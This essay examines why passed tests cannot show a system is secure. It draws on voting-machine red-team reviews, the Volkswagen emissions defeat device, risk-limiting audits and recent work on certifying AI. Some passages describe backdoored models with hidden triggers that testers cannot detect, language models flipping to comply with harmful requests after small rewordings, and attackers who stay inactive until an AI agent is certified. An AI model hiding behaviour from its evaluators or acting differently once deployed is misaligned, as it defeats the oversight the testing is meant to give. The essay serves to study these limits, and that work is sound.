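Passing random tests gives some assurance against an attacker who has to guess. If a program has passed a million of them, someone who makes 10,000 guesses from the same distribution has at most about a 3% chance of success, at the same 95% confidence. This is useful if the system's workings really are secret, but it helps little under the ballot scanner's threat model, in which the attacker has the source code.

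Some recent proposals for certifying AI systems rest on random sampling. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that assessors then use a statistical tool to check whether a system meets it. The tool makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often they lead to a wrong answer. Levy and Perl say that it treats failures as natural, random events and does not measure vulnerability to malicious attacks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding when a system is safe to release, and it likewise assumes independent tests from a fixed distribution of real inputs. Methods like these may work well for accidents, but someone could misread the resulting certificate as a claim about safety against attackers.

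Some real systems could also be harder to test than the four-byte example, in which anyone could search all the numbers in 50 days. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers AI models whose unsafe behaviour depends on a rare trigger. If each of *m* tests has a chance *ε* of setting off the trigger, testers can expect to set it off *mε* times. When *mε* is small, no one who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk. In the four-byte example, *mε* is about 0.0002. The paper also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could hide a trigger so well that no efficient tester without the secret key could tell the unsafe behaviour from safe behaviour.

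### Repeated attempts

An attacker does not need a method that always works if he can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. After 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%.

After 30,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 95%. A computer that makes one attempt a second finishes the first 10,000 in less than three hours. The attacker might also make one attempt on each of 10,000 machines, if breaking into any one of them is enough.

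The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from their own failed attacks. If they make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate below about 1% per attempt. But if the rate is just under that limit, an attacker who uses the same methods and also gets 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This holds whenever the attacker gets as many attempts as the testers, because the limit is by definition the rate at which *n* failures in a row have a 5% chance. To show that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need nearly 60 times as many attempts, all unsuccessful.

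The assumption of independence matters. A scanner that rejects an altered memory card will probably reject it again, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying. A designer can also limit the number of attempts. If the system locks after ten, an attacker with a 0.01% chance per attempt has about a 0.1% chance overall. AI models are more exposed to repeated attempts because small changes to a request can change the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in syntax.

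### When tests can prove a universal claim

Scripted tests can prove that no input causes a failure if there are few enough inputs to try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can check all of these roughly 7.3 million dates very quickly, provided it has a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right. A laboratory could also try all 4.3 billion values of the four-byte number, just as the attacker could. But every extra bit doubles the work, so trying every value of an eight-byte number at the same speed would take more than 580 million years.

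The testers' list of inputs must also include everything that affects the result. If a program reads the clock, the date is an input, and a test that never changes the date will miss malicious code set to run only after approval.

When there are too many cases to test, a proof can sometimes reduce them to a manageable number. A ballot with four contests of ten ovals each can be filled in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. If someone proves that the scanner counts each contest without regard to marks in the other three, and that earlier ballots do not affect how it reads the next one, testers need to try only the 1,024 possible patterns in each contest, or 4,096 in total. If all of those pass, the scanner will interpret all 1.1 trillion patterns correctly. Without the proof, the same 4,096 passes would leave nearly all of them untested.

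This is a practical version of Dijkstra's advice to use the structure of a mechanism, and engineers can design a machine to make it easier. In *On Voting Machine Design for Verification and Testability*, Sturton, Jha and colleagues designed a voting machine so that they could check it with both proof and testing. They specified formally what each component should do and proved that their hardware design did it. They found it harder to prove that the components together would behave as a voter would expect, because people's expectations are difficult to express formally, so they used systematic testing for that part. Wagner, who had earlier found the scanner's bugs, was one of the designers.

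A proof about a system holds only if its assumptions are true. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people prove things about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives an example. Researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that leaks information in a way the proof did not cover. The paper also describes bugs that people missed in formally verified software because a specification was incomplete or an axiom was false.

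Even a proof with a false assumption is usually more useful to a defender than a million random tests. The proof's assumptions are written down, so a reviewer can check whether an attacker could make any of them false. A record of random tests gives the reviewer no such list to check.

### Herley's argument

Many standards list precautions as necessary for every secure system, and one might turn to such a list if passed tests cannot show that a system is secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that observation can never prove such a list wrong. His argument follows from the asymmetry between passing and failing a test.

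Calling a system secure means that certain bad outcomes will not happen, now or in the future. People can observe a successful attack, but they can't observe that no attack will ever succeed. For the same reason, no one can refute the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting it would take a shorter password that is known to be secure, and people can observe only that no one has broken a password yet. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A defender of the rule can reply that he was lucky, and no number of further years without incident would prove otherwise.

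Herley argues that we cannot falsify a claim that a security measure is necessary, or that a system without it is insecure. His argument does not extend to a manufacturer's claim that a measure is sufficient for security, which one successful attack would prove wrong.

Even the weaker claim that "this measure improves security" is hard to disprove. Suppose people who take the precaution fare no better than people who don't. A defender of the measure can say that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers currently have an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Each reply may be true, but together they allow the defender to explain away almost any result.

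As a result, lists of precautions tend to grow. People add measures in response to new attacks, but no observation would justify dropping one, and nobody can rank the measures by how much they help. Herley's main examples are rules for passwords. Someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley concludes that no one gets any feedback on whether such rules work, not that they are useless. He also considers the waste less serious where most of the cost comes once, at the start. This applies to many of the requirements in a voting standard, since a manufacturer can build in a protection once and sell it many times.

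Herley considers the natural reply, which is to make the claim more specific. If a claim states the conditions under which a measure should make a difference, and no difference appears when those conditions hold, the claim is false. The conditions have to be precise. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be refuted, because its defender can always say that the attacker in the test was not motivated enough.

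A threat model can specify what would refute a security claim. One such claim is that an attacker who can rewrite the card but lacks the signing key cannot make Diebold's touchscreen machine accept an altered card. Testers can attempt this without the key, and a single success would show that the claim is false. If capable testers try hard and fail, the claim has passed a test that could have refuted it, but it remains unproven for attacks they did not think of.

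A claim that can be tested in this way may still be the wrong one. An attacker may do something the threat model excludes, and then the system meets its stated goal but still fails. Herley notes that a successful attack may expose the mistake if the model's writers underestimate what an attacker can do. If they overestimate it, no observation will correct them, and the defenders may go on paying for protection they never needed.

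*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims as the philosopher Karl Popper treated scientific theories, holding them provisionally and revising them when a counterexample turns up. This is a sensible answer to Herley, but it carries a risk that scientists seldom face. For an election office, the counterexample may be an attack on a real election, so the office has good reason to pay someone to look for one beforehand.

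## What attack reviews found in approved voting systems

In 2007 California and Ohio each hired outside experts to attack the voting systems their counties used. All of these systems had passed laboratory testing and held state approval, but the experts found ways to compromise each one.

In 2003 the activist Bev Harris discovered that Diebold had left its source code on a server open to the public. Computer scientists from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities then analysed the code for the company's AccuVote-TS touchscreen machine. They judged it "far below even the most minimal security standards applicable in other contexts", as quoted in *An Experience in Testing the Security of Real-world Electronic Voting Systems*. The team had no machine to try its attacks on, and the Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)* described the software only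 as "purportedly" from a major vendor's machine. Later studies that included the hardware and the election procedures confirmed the main results.

In 2006 a Princeton team obtained a Diebold voting machine from a private party and showed that malicious software could steal votes and alter the machine's records and logs to match. The team also built a virus that spread this software between machines. A standard furniture key opened the door that protected the memory card.

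Both studies looked at one model of machine. A county's voting system also includes a central computer that prepares the ballots and adds up the results, scanners for paper ballots, and the cards or cartridges that carry data between them. Outsiders had never had access to all of these parts and the source code at the same time.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Matt Bishop of UC Davis oversaw the red teams, which acted as attackers. David Wagner of Berkeley oversaw the teams that read the source code and the documents, including earlier laboratory reports. Blaze writes in *California voting systems code review now released* that there were 42 reviewers.

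The reviewers had the machines, the source code and the state's technical information, but little time. Schneier reports in *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that Bishop complained the study started only in mid-June and had to end by 20 July. Some documents arrived on 13 July, too late to help the red teams, and some useful software never arrived. The team reviewing Sequoia's source code spent its first week waiting for the code.

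All three red teams succeeded. According to *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007), the teams were to assume nothing about procedural safeguards that vendors, the state or the counties might have added. The vendors later objected to this condition.

The source code teams found similar faults in all three products. Sherr, Stegers, Yee and others (2007) reported significant weaknesses throughout the Sequoia system. Its programmers had devised their own way of encrypting passwords, which was to add three letters to the end. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* quotes the Sequoia team as saying it "could not find a single instance of correctly used cryptography" that served its apparent purpose. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart sometimes used no cryptography, so a voting machine would accept new software from any computer that appeared to be the county's.

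The most serious finding was that malicious software could spread through a whole county. In *Risks of E-voting*, Bishop and Wagner (2007) explain that an infected voting machine could infect the county's central computer when it returned its results. At the next election, the central computer could infect every voting machine in the county. An attacker could start this by tampering with one machine left overnight in a polling place. On some systems, a voter could do it in under a minute while casting a ballot.

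On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and reapproved them with conditions. The conditions included stricter security requirements and rules for manual tallies after elections, according to the California Secretary of State's office. She also withdrew approval from a fourth system, InkaVote Plus, used by Los Angeles County, because its maker, ES&S, had not complied with the review. InkaVote Plus had its own red team and source code reviews that autumn, and Bowen approved it with conditions in January 2008.

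### From a list of assumptions to an attack

Balzarotti and seven colleagues tested Sequoia's system in California and then ES&S's system in Ohio. They first mapped how information moves through an election. The county's computer creates a ballot definition, a cartridge carries it to the voting machine, and a cartridge later carries the votes back.

Next they listed the assumptions the system relied on at each step. One was that officials would notice if anyone altered a cartridge in transit. For each assumption, they wrote a misuse case describing what would go wrong if it were false. They then looked for a way to make the assumption false on the real equipment.

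In one example, the attacker is a corrupt official who wants to change the results of his own precinct. The written procedures show that he handles the results cartridge. The source code shows that the data on the cartridge is encrypted, but that the key is on the same cartridge. He can therefore change the results and encrypt them again, and the county's computer will accept them.

Unlike conformance testers, who write a test case for each requirement, these reviewers wrote one for each assumption. A conformance tester can confirm that the system encrypts results as required, but the corrupt official can still change them.

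The team also had to build much of its own equipment. Neither vendor supplied a working way to compile its software, so the researchers modified the compiled programs directly and wrote tools to read and write the cartridges. This let them run their attacks on real machines, which the Hopkins–Rice team could not do.

### Ohio's EVEREST

Jennifer Brunner, Ohio's Secretary of State, wanted a broader study. Her office's *Project EVEREST* (2007) describes parallel tests of the systems Ohio had bought from ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's election business. A security company, MicroSolved, ran penetration tests. SysTest, a laboratory that temporarily lost its accreditation a year later, examined performance, configuration and election operations. University teams read the source code and attacked the equipment. A bipartisan group of Ohio election officials then reviewed the findings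 in light of their experience running elections.

*Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, by Butler, Enck and colleagues, describes the review by the Pennsylvania State University team. The team had nine weeks to examine more than 360,000 lines of Hart's code and 330,000 of Premier's, as well as dozens of pieces of equipment. It first confirmed faults reported in earlier studies, partly to learn how the systems worked. It reported a new fault only after someone other than the finder had independently confirmed it from a written description.

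The team doubled the number of publicly known vulnerabilities in Premier's systems and found more than 25 new ones in Hart's. The rate of discovery was still rising when the study ended. It should have been falling if the reviewers were close to finding all the faults, so the published total reflects the length of the study more than the number of faults in the machines.

Some of the attacks required few resources. The team showed that a voter could cast an unlimited number of ballots on a Premier touchscreen and erase most of the evidence. A poll worker with a screwdriver and about two minutes alone with a Hart scanner could replace the software that counted a precinct's votes. This broke three seals, so officials might notice, but they could not determine from the broken seals what the votes had been.

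Brunner announced in December 2007 that the systems had "critical security failures", Government Technology reported. The activist news site The Brad Blog reported in *‘CRITICAL SECURITY FAILURES’ LEADS OHIO SEC. OF STATE TO RECOMMEND BAN* that she called for an end to touchscreen voting machines and to scanners in polling places. Counties would instead count paper ballots centrally, which would give an attacker fewer points of entry.

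### What the scripts had missed

Many of these flaws were not subtle, and a better laboratory would have caught some of them with an ordinary checklist. Sequoia's touchscreen and Diebold's machines both contained interpreters, despite federal restrictions on interpreted code. Sequoia's interpreter could reset a counter that was supposed to be tamper-proof.

A laboratory could follow a checklist perfectly and still miss other flaws. A common error in voting software was to copy data into a space in memory without checking that it would fit, which can let an attacker take control of the machine. A standard might require a size check before every copy, but Balzarotti and colleagues found cases in which the programmer's check compared the size of the data with itself instead of with the space available. Such a check always passes, so a tester who looked only for the presence of a check would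 miss the error.

A flaw can also depend on the machine's settings. In its normal configuration, the Hart scanner rejected a photocopy of a ballot it had already scanned, so it would have correctly passed a scripted test of this protection. But the Pennsylvania team could change the scanner's configuration without a password, and one setting allowed duplicate ballots. With that setting on, the team ran an election using photocopies of a single ballot, and the system counted them all.

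Combined attacks were the hardest for the laboratories to foresee. For example, one tester might find that somebody could alter the ballot data on a cartridge, and reasonably call the fault minor, assuming the touchscreen handles bad data safely. Another might find that bad ballot data could make the touchscreen run an attacker's program, but also consider this minor, assuming nobody can alter a cartridge. Together, the two faults would give an attacker control of every touchscreen that reads the cartridge.

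In the attack on ES&S's system, a single infected touchscreen passed the malicious software to the cartridge that officials used to set up the others. After the election, the cartridge carried it to the county's central computer, and from there it could reach the machines again at the next election. The attack on Sequoia's system spread from the county office to the machines. In both cases, the malicious software behaved normally during the tests that officials run before an election.

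Every step used a transfer the system was designed to make. A functional test of each transfer would have passed, because the ballot data and the votes arrived correctly. To see the danger, someone had to trace malicious data through several components and check what each one trusted. Balzarotti and colleagues say they would not have recognised these large-scale threats if they had analysed the system piece by piece.

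### Source code, procedures and the lack of known attacks

Vendors and some election officials thought the reviews were unfair. The reviewers had source code and unhurried access to the machines, which a real attacker might lack, and they ignored the guards, locks, seals and two-person rules that protect machines in an election. Hart InterCivic (2007) told the state that election security depends on "People, Processes, Procedures, Policies, and Technology", and that the red team had examined only the technology.

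The complaint about source code is the weaker of the two. Diebold's code had been on a public server, and the Princeton team had obtained a machine. Vendors' employees already have the code, and a laboratory cannot assume that all of them will always be honest and careful. The reviewers also had only weeks to work and lacked some of the documents, limits that a real attacker would not have. Blaze, who led the team that read Sequoia's code, replied that the red teams had succeeded because the security mechanisms did not work, not because they had "cheated".

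Hart's argument about procedures was stronger. The red teams showed what someone could do with access to a machine, but not how likely anyone is to get that access during an election. A county that keeps its machines under constant guard faces less risk than one that does not, and a complete estimate of the risk would have to account for how well the machines are guarded.

But the procedures were often weaker than they sounded. Counties commonly delivered machines a week or more before the election, and the machines might sit in a school gym or an official's garage until then. Balzarotti and colleagues could get past almost all of the seals on the touchscreens, often without leaving evidence. When they reported one problem, a vendor answered that it could not occur because it would violate the procedures, but an attacker has no reason to follow them.

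Officials also said that nobody had seen such an attack in an election. At the May 2007 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, EAC chair Donetta Davidson said the only hacked machine she knew of was the one in Princeton's laboratory. Representative Maloney answered that an attack could have happened without anyone being aware of it.

Maloney was right that the lack of known attacks would be good evidence of safety if an attack would probably leave traces. But the reviewers had shown that malicious software could delete itself after the count, and that an attacker could rewrite the audit logs. Officials would therefore probably see nothing unusual whether or not someone had stolen votes, so the lack of known attacks is very weak evidence of safety. It is not evidence of theft either, and none of these reviews claimed to have found a stolen election.

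### A laboratory's reading of the California findings

Two years later, the laboratory iBeta wrote a plan for testing Premier's Assure 1.2, a successor to the Diebold system that California had reviewed. According to The Brad Blog's *CA Computer Scientists Charge U.S. EAC Misused Security Findings*, iBeta interpreted the California review as concluding that the system's vulnerabilities "depend almost entirely on the effectiveness of the election procedures". It therefore planned "no additional testing" of the system's security properties.

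The EAC told iBeta in April 2009 that the proposed tests appeared sufficient "to fully test the system", and it certified Assure 1.2 that August. Aaron Burstein and Joseph Lorenzo Hall, who had worked on the California review, then wrote to the EAC in protest, and twelve other participants signed the letter.

They argued that iBeta had misunderstood the review. California's experts had found the technical protections so inadequate that only the strictest procedures could compensate. "The vulnerabilities are present, regardless of the election procedures," they wrote. The letter said that the EAC should not have approved the plan and had missed an opportunity to make voting systems more secure.

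Butler and colleagues had written that the flaws in the Hart and Premier systems left election security "almost entirely" to physical procedures. They meant this as a criticism, but iBeta seems to have mistaken it for a division of labour, in which procedures provide security and the laboratory can test other things. EJS, in *Federally Approved Voting System*, a post on the site of the OSET Institute, which develops election technology, concluded that iBeta had done "practically zero security testing".

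In its October 2009 reply, the EAC disputed the claim that iBeta had done no additional security testing. Whatever testing iBeta eventually did, the approved plan shows how, in a certification process, a finding of insecurity can become a reason to test less.

### Georgia's ImageCast X

A later dispute in Georgia was also about how far to trust procedures. Georgia's voters use Dominion's ImageCast X, a federally certified touchscreen device that prints a paper ballot. The ballot shows the voter's choices both in words and in a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, which voters cannot read.

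In a lawsuit over the system, a federal court let two experts for the plaintiffs, Alex Halderman and Drew Springall, examine one of the devices. Halderman had worked on both the Princeton study and the California review. Their report, *Security Analysis of Georgia's ImageCast X Ballot Marking Devices* (2021), remained largely secret until June 2023. Halderman and Springall found that an attacker could install malicious software on a device or spread it to devices from a county's central computer. The software could change the QR codes alone or both the codes and the words.

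In June 2022, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities. CISA said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election, but it advised officials to reduce the risk promptly, including by auditing the part of the ballot that people can read.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reached a much more reassuring conclusion in a report that Dominion commissioned. It judged the proposed attacks infeasible in practice because most would affect only one device at a time and too few votes to matter, and access controls would prevent the one that could spread widely. MITRE assumed that officials strictly and effectively controlled access to Dominion's hardware and software.

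That assumption had already failed in at least one Georgia county. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County let outsiders into the election office, and the outsiders copied the state's voting software. Nobody has shown that they changed any votes. But an analysis that depends on nobody getting in should at least cover what would happen if somebody did. Halderman and Springall's report is more useful to an election official on this point than MITRE's.

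### Swiss Post

In early 2019 Swiss Post invited hackers to attack its new internet voting system and gave researchers access to the source code. About 3,000 people signed up for the four-week test. None managed to manipulate a vote or break into the electronic ballot box.

Meanwhile, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were reading the system's code. To protect secrecy, the system shuffles the encrypted votes before anyone decrypts them. It then produces a mathematical proof meant to show that the shuffle changed no votes, so that auditors do not have to trust the computers. The researchers found that someone running the shuffle could replace votes and still produce a proof that the auditors' software would accept.

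Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its secured computers and help from insiders with specialist knowledge, and that the flaw was in a new feature no canton had yet used in a real vote. These limits reduced the immediate danger, but the proof was meant to protect voters by detecting attacks even from insiders who controlled the computers.

The researchers soon found another flaw, this time in a part of the system that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but withdrew the system from the votes in May 2019.

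### Software independence

The reviews strengthened the case for paper records with routine audits, which Wagner had urged at the 2007 hearing as the most effective way to make electronic voting more reliable, secure and trustworthy.

He was asking for software independence, which requires that if an undetected software fault changes the outcome, someone can still detect the change. The software does not have to be correct. A paperless touchscreen fails this requirement because its software makes the only record of the votes. An election with paper ballots and a scanner can meet it, since people can count the ballots by hand and compare the totals.

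Paper records help catch errors only if someone checks them. Wagner told the committee that 27 states used paper records that voters could check, but only 13 of those states audited them. In November he and Bishop counted 16 states that required audits. Elsewhere, a scanner's miscount could go undetected even when paper records would have revealed it.

A full hand count would settle who won, but it is slow and expensive. A risk-limiting audit usually requires far fewer ballots. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count decides the election. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early and let a wrong outcome stand.

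### A worked audit

Suppose a scanner reports that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and officials choose a risk limit of 10%. Lindeman, Stark and Yates describe a suitable method in *BRAVO* (2012). The officials start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. They multiply the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, for each Alice ballot and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, for each Bob ballot. They stop when the score reaches 1/0.10, or 10.

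To see why this limits the risk, suppose the scanner was wrong and the contest was a tie. Each draw is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so the score stays the same on average. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. His chance of ever reaching ten dollars is at most one in ten. If Bob actually won, the bets are worse than fair, so the chance is even smaller.

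If the reported result is right, the score tends to rise. It is easiest to calculate how fast by using logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. Each ballot adds on average

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.00501.

The logarithm of the score has to reach ln(10), or about 2.303. The last ballot usually carries it slightly too far, and the standard approximation allows for this by adding half the logarithm of 1.1, about 0.048. The expected number of ballots is therefore

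(2.303 + 0.048) / 0.00501 ≈ 470.

The number varies with which ballots happen to be drawn. If the audit is still running after 470 ballots and 259 of them are for Alice, the score is about 11.6 and the officials can stop. With 258, the score is only 9.5 and they have to continue.

The average would still be about 470 ballots if ten million people had voted. The margin matters much more than the number of voters. At 51% to 49%, the same formula gives about 11,600 ballots, and in a very close contest officials may as well count every ballot.

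Unlike random tests of a machine's inputs, the audit also works against an attacker who has changed the count. It samples the ballots cast in the election, and officials choose them at random after the scanner has reported its result, so the attacker cannot choose which ones they check. The calculation holds whatever the attacker did to the software, even if no tester had imagined it.

An audit of the paper ballots assumes that the set is complete and unaltered, and that each ballot shows what the voter chose. If an attacker has changed the paper so that it favours the wrong candidate, the audit will probably confirm the wrong winner.

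The 2007 reviews found ways to tamper with touchscreen voting machines' paper records. Balzarotti and colleagues designed malicious software for touchscreens with an attached printer. One version changed a vote and printed the altered vote, which could go unnoticed because few voters in studies had noticed errors on the printout. Another version waited for the voter to leave, then cancelled the printed record and printed a new one. In both cases, the paper record matched the electronic count. In Ohio, the Pennsylvania team found a way to make a touchscreen's printed records unreadable without disturbing a seal.

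Ballots that voters mark by hand are safer in this respect, because a scanner can miscount them but cannot change the marks. The ImageCast X falls in between. Auditors who read the words on its ballots will catch a device that alters only the QR codes, but if the device alters the words too, only a voter who checks the ballot can catch it.

Even hand-marked ballots can go missing, and someone with access to the storage room can add more. So before drawing the first ballot, officials need to compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, and check who has had access to the boxes since the polls closed.

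## When a system or an attacker can tell that it is being tested

The malicious software that Balzarotti and colleagues wrote for voting machines behaved normally during the tests that officials run before an election. Treating a clean test as evidence about election day assumes that the machine behaves the same way on both occasions. Every sign-off test depends on this assumption, and so does the 3/*n* limit. If a system fails at one rate during tests and another in use, a run of passes limits only the rate during tests.

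Many products behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A bridge carries an inspector's lorry just as it carries any other lorry of the same weight. But software can respond to information about its surroundings, and a scripted test has features that ordinary use lacks, so software may behave differently when it is being tested.

### The standard driving cycle

In most countries, regulators test a new car model's exhaust before the manufacturer can sell it. The car stands on rollers that let its wheels turn while it stays in place, and it must follow a prescribed speed from one second to the next. The American cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city trip and covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, at an average of 21.2 mph. The rules also fix other conditions, such as the temperature of the laboratory.

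The test's rules are public and precise, for much the same reasons that voting laboratories use scripts, but this also makes the test easy to recognise. Hardly anyone on a real road would match the distance set by the test at every moment for half an hour, and nobody would do it without turning the steering wheel.

According to *Facets of Software Doping* (2018), an emissions test is meant to verify that a car's emissions stay below a threshold "in general". People therefore expect a car that passes to stay clean when someone drives it a little differently, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not.

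Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. The software's inputs included steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the EPA notice to the company quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

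Volkswagen had something to gain from cheating on the test because emissions controls have drawbacks. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine, for example, reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

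### What the engine software did

Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the code in *How They Did It* (2017). The cars used a Bosch engine computer, and the researchers found no sign that the car makers had written any of its software. Bosch wrote it, and each manufacturer set the parameters for its own models.

One part of the code checked whether a test might be under way, and another changed how the engine ran. The first part, labelled an "acoustic condition", compared the distance a car had covered with the distance it would have covered by then in a known test. It stored several of these distance profiles, one of which closely followed FTP-75. Once a trip no longer matched any of them, the engine switched to its ordinary road settings. Some versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions, also checked the steering wheel.

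The software kept the engine running cleanly until something ruled out a test. A car would therefore sometimes run cleanly on an ordinary trip, which did Volkswagen little harm, but it would rarely run dirty in the laboratory. The standard test could not reveal the difference between laboratory and road emissions, however many times regulators repeated it or however accurate their instruments were.

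Contag and colleagues could find it because they read the code. They also built a tool that searches engine software for comparisons with known driving cycles. The tool completed its analysis of 924 software versions, taking under two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device (the legal term for such a mechanism) in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of those, at least one of the stored profiles was active. The versions came from car-tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's website for repair shops, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of cars affected.

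The tool can miss other defeat devices because it looks for the kind that Volkswagen used. The researchers read another manufacturer's code and documents and found that the Fiat 500X used a timer instead, which a regulator checking only for Volkswagen's method would have missed. The car cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test takes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

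Such devices do not need advanced software. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors set some Cadillacs to run on a richer mixture of fuel and air when the air conditioning was on. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested the cars with the air conditioning off, so they missed the excess emissions. The company had to recall the cars and pay an $11 million fine.

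### Measurements on the road

The first evidence against Volkswagen came from driving the cars outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel vehicles and drove them over five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They first checked each vehicle for fault codes and found none.

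One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The report's summary does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third vehicle met the limit on every route except a hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The two Volkswagens' high emissions on the road were suspicious because the same cars had emitted only 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre on FTP-75 in a California laboratory, roughly half the limit or less. In one respect the road tests should have been easier, because the engines were already warm, and engines normally emit more after a cold start. High road emissions alone would not have proved cheating, since hills make an engine work harder and even the third vehicle did badly on them.

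Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three vehicles, but their study led the EPA and California's regulator to question Volkswagen. According to the EPA, the company admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice covered model years back to 2009, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

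A week later the EPA began testing all 2015 and 2016 diesel models on sale in the country with new procedures designed to detect defeat devices. ScienceBlog reports that these tests led directly to a second notice on 2 November, which alleged violations in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models. The EPA found in less than six weeks what the standard test had missed for years, although by then the agency knew what to look for.

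### An attacker who waits for the certificate

The cars show that a system can pass a test by behaving differently during it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm this can do after approval. The October 2026 preprint covers robots and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks).

Singh's attacker is someone outside the system who can interfere with it, for instance by altering the information that reaches a robot's planning software. The system itself need not be deceptive. The attacker does nothing during testing and starts to interfere once the evaluator has issued a certificate.

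The result depends on several assumptions. While the attacker is inactive, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would if there were no attacker. The attacker can see when the evaluator issues the certificate and still has access afterwards. The evaluator never withdraws the certificate and does not inspect what happens later. Finally, the evaluator has to be willing to certify sound systems most of the time. (One who rejected everything would never certify a compromised system, but would be of no use to anybody.)

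Under these assumptions, the expected number of extra failures that the attacker can cause is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

*H* is the number of uses the certificate permits. *v* is the chance of failure per use while the attacker is interfering, and *p* is the chance of failure per use when nobody interferes. *γ* is the largest acceptable chance that the evaluator refuses to certify a system nobody is attacking.

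Until the certificate appears, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so the attacked system is certified just as often, with probability at least 1 − *γ*. The attacker then raises the chance of failure in each use from *p* to *v*, which adds *H*(*v* − *p*) expected failures over *H* uses. Multiplying this by the chance of certification gives the result.

Suppose the certificate permits 40 uses, the system fails 90% of the time under attack and 22.5% of the time otherwise, and the evaluator may refuse at most 5% of sound systems. Then

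40 × (0.9 − 0.225) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 26.

A certified system would fail in about 9 of 40 uses without an attack and 36 of 40 with one, a difference of 27. The 5% chance of refusal lowers the average difference to about 26.

The 22.5% failure rate comes from a simulated task in which robots work together. A "failure" means that the software told the robots to move closer to each other than a set distance, not that they collided.

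### Why a stricter test does not lower the bound

The formula has no term for the length of the test or the pass mark. Even if an evaluator ran ten times as many trials, or chose them at random, the inactive attacker would still pass whenever a sound system did. The test's guarantee can still hold, because it covers only the system's behaviour during the assessment, and the attacker changes that behaviour later.

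The evaluator can lower the bound by refusing more systems. Raising *γ* from 5% to 50% reduces the expected number of extra failures from about 26 to 13.5, but half of all sound systems may then fail to get a certificate. Issuing the certificate later does not help if it still permits 40 uses. Issuing four certificates for ten uses each does not help either if the attacker can stop interfering during every new assessment, because the four together would still allow about 26 extra failures.

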